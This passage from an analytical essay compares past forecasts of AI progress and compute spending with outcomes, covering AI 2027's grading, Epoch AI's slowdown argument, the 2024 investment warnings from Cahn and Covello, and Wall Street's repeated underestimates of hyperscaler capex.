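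The last row combines METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration (1.9 times) and of the share due to AI (about 80%), which gives 1 + (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.7. This is close to the forecast, but it comes from one lab, and METR's measure covers all progress in capability, while the forecast covers only software research.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of the group's own scenario, found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as forecast. Compute was mostly on schedule, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. Capability lagged on some tests, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems. The forecast was a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

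The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally gives a pace of 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. The authors preferred to average by category, because most of their uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI. Later in 2026 they raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%.

At 65% of the forecast pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32. The scenario's takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. AI Futures Project expects the takeoff to come somewhat later than that, because growth in training compute and research staff should slow.

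The hardest test of Dean's forecast will come in 2027, when AI is supposed to speed up research fourfold in the first quarter, 50-fold in the third and 2,000-fold in the fourth. A speed-up of 1.7 times in late 2026 is consistent with that path, but also with one on which compute shortages keep the speed-up from rising above three or four times.

### Epoch AI's case for a slowdown

Epoch AI expected investors to expand compute about tenfold at a time because of the risk of overbuilding. Nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors would pay for one expansion and see what the resulting models earned before paying for the next.

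Each step also takes longer, because larger projects have to wait for slower kinds of construction.

| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
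| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. It estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take almost three years. An extra year would slow growth to about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI projected that such delays would add up, so that a single lab would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030.

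So far, growth has sped up. Epoch AI put OpenAI's yearly compute spending at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025. If it had grown 2.2-fold, it would have reached about $29 billion a year later, but OpenAI is spending about $50 billion in 2026.

The labs avoided much of the wait by renting hardware that cloud companies had already ordered. They also committed to the next step before seeing results from the last one. About half of Anthropic's commitments fall due after 2030, though some contracts have exit clauses, so the labs kept a little of the caution that Epoch AI expected.

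The argument may still prove right, but later than expected. OpenAI had only about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could grow faster than chip production by outbidding other customers, but it can't do that indefinitely. OpenAI expects its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 GW, capacity would be growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

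Epoch AI also expected slower growth in compute to slow AI progress. That prediction hasn't been properly tested, because compute kept growing. But Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't depend on faster growth in training compute, so better algorithms might make up for at least some of a future slowdown.

### The warnings of 2024

Cahn estimated how much customers would have to pay for AI to justify a year of data center spending. He took the yearly revenue that Nvidia was heading for, doubled it to cover buildings, power and other costs, and doubled it again so that the companies selling AI could earn a 50% gross margin:

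$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

He assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year from AI, and that several other companies would each earn less. That still left a gap of about $500 billion. He also thought that the GPU shortage was almost over and that Nvidia's next chip would bring a "final surge in demand." Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since risen from $26 billion to $115.8 billion.

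In July 2026 Cahn repeated the calculation and found that data centers would have to bring in $1.5 trillion over their lifetimes to justify one year of spending, and about $3 trillion to justify all the spending since ChatGPT came out (dcahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*). Spread over six years, the original $600 billion is $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $130 billion a year. But that revenue also has to cover the newer chips, and $3 trillion over six years is $500 billion a year. Revenue still trails spending, as Cahn warned, but investors have kept funding it.

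Covello asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve, and doubted that its costs would fall far enough. As an example, he said AI updated data in his team's financial models faster than people did, but at six times the cost. If costs fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for a fixed level of performance, AI would have become cheaper than people at this task within about nine months.

He guessed that investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses didn't become more apparent within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025. Coding became one such use, and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning over $500 million a year. Brook Dane, a fund manager at the same bank, had said that if AI ended up only writing code and answering customers, the industry was "massively overspending" (Goldman Sachs). In his July update, Cahn said AI coding had made it clearer how the data centers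 could be paid for.

Covello's advice on spending was much better than his view of the technology. He expected large technology companies to keep building because they feared missing out, and to stop only when profits fell. He therefore told investors to keep their shares in chipmakers and other suppliers.

The longer-term forecasts in the same report can't be fully checked until 2034. Daron Acemoglu expected few or no transformative changes within ten years and doubted that more data and GPUs would improve AI quickly. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expected AI to raise US productivity by 9% over the decade.

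### Wall Street's misses

Stock analysts publish forecasts of each company's capex, and the average of these is the consensus. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that the hyperscalers' capex would grow by about 20%, according to Goldman Sachs (2025). The consensus for 2026 was about $540 billion in January, judging from figures in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. The actual growth figures in the table come from Vanguard's totals, and the 2026 total includes spending that hasn't happened yet.

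| Year | Growth expected in January | Actual growth | How far the consensus fell short of actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 20% | 73% | 30% |
| 2026 | 30% | 87% | 30% |

Analysts seem to wait for companies to announce their plans. In early 2025, they expected Alphabet to spend $58.7 billion that year, but the company then announced $75 billion (S&P Global (2025)) and ended up spending $91 billion. In early 2026, analysts raised their total for the year by $127 billion during one round of quarterly results, which closed more than half of the gap. Higher memory prices, rather than more equipment, explain part of the remaining gap.

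In January 2026, Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs predicted that AI spending would beat the consensus, but even he expected its growth to slow during the year, Fortune (2026) reported. Growth sped up instead. By August, analysts had raised their forecast of Alphabet's 2027 spending from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*.

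Aschenbrenner forecast Nvidia's revenue more accurately than the analysts did. He noted in 2024 that they expected $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025, and he predicted over $200 billion. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

The consensus forecast for 2027 is about $1.1 trillion, and it stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If the 2027 forecast is also 30% below actual spending, the companies will spend nearly $1.6 trillion. But the supply of accelerators for 2027 is largely settled, so much of an overshoot that large would have to come from buildings, advance payments or higher prices.

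### What a correct spending forecast is worth

People with very different views of AI made similar spending forecasts. Aschenbrenner supported his numbers with a forecast from the chipmaker AMD, which expected a $400 billion market for accelerators by 2027. He thought AMD was much less convinced than he was that human-level AI was coming. Nvidia's revenue alone will pass $400 billion in the year to January 2027. Goldman Sachs extrapolates AI investment to 1.4% of world output in 2028, which would be close to Aschenbrenner's $2 trillion, without assuming an intelligence explosion. Spending on that scale would therefore do little to show whose view of AI is right.

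Dean makes a similar distinction within *AI 2027*. He describes his forecasts of chip production and distribution as relatively independent of the scenario, but says his forecasts of how the leading lab uses its compute depend on AI improving rapidly. The success of the chip production and distribution forecasts is therefore weak evidence for the scenario.

The expectation that spending would improve capability through much larger training runs also looks doubtful. Dean forecast a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026. Anthropic trained some models that advanced the frontier with less than a fortieth of that. Other labs may have trained larger models, but a lab clearly didn't need runs of the forecast size to keep up.

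Compute stayed mostly on schedule, but *AI 2027*'s forecasters pushed back their dates for automated AI research during 2025. In early 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Months earlier, Cahn had written in Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* (2025) that the new consensus put human-level AI in the 2030s at the earliest.

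The record is also short, and people tend to remember the forecasts that came close. For example, Sam Altman reportedly tried in early 2024 to raise up to $7 trillion for AI computing, which few people now count as a spending forecast. The analysts' three misses all come from one boom. Even if each year's forecast were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all three would be too low one time in eight. Adding 40% to the consensus every January would have come within 8% of actual spending in all three years without any knowledge of AI, but the same rule would fail badly in the first year that spending fell.
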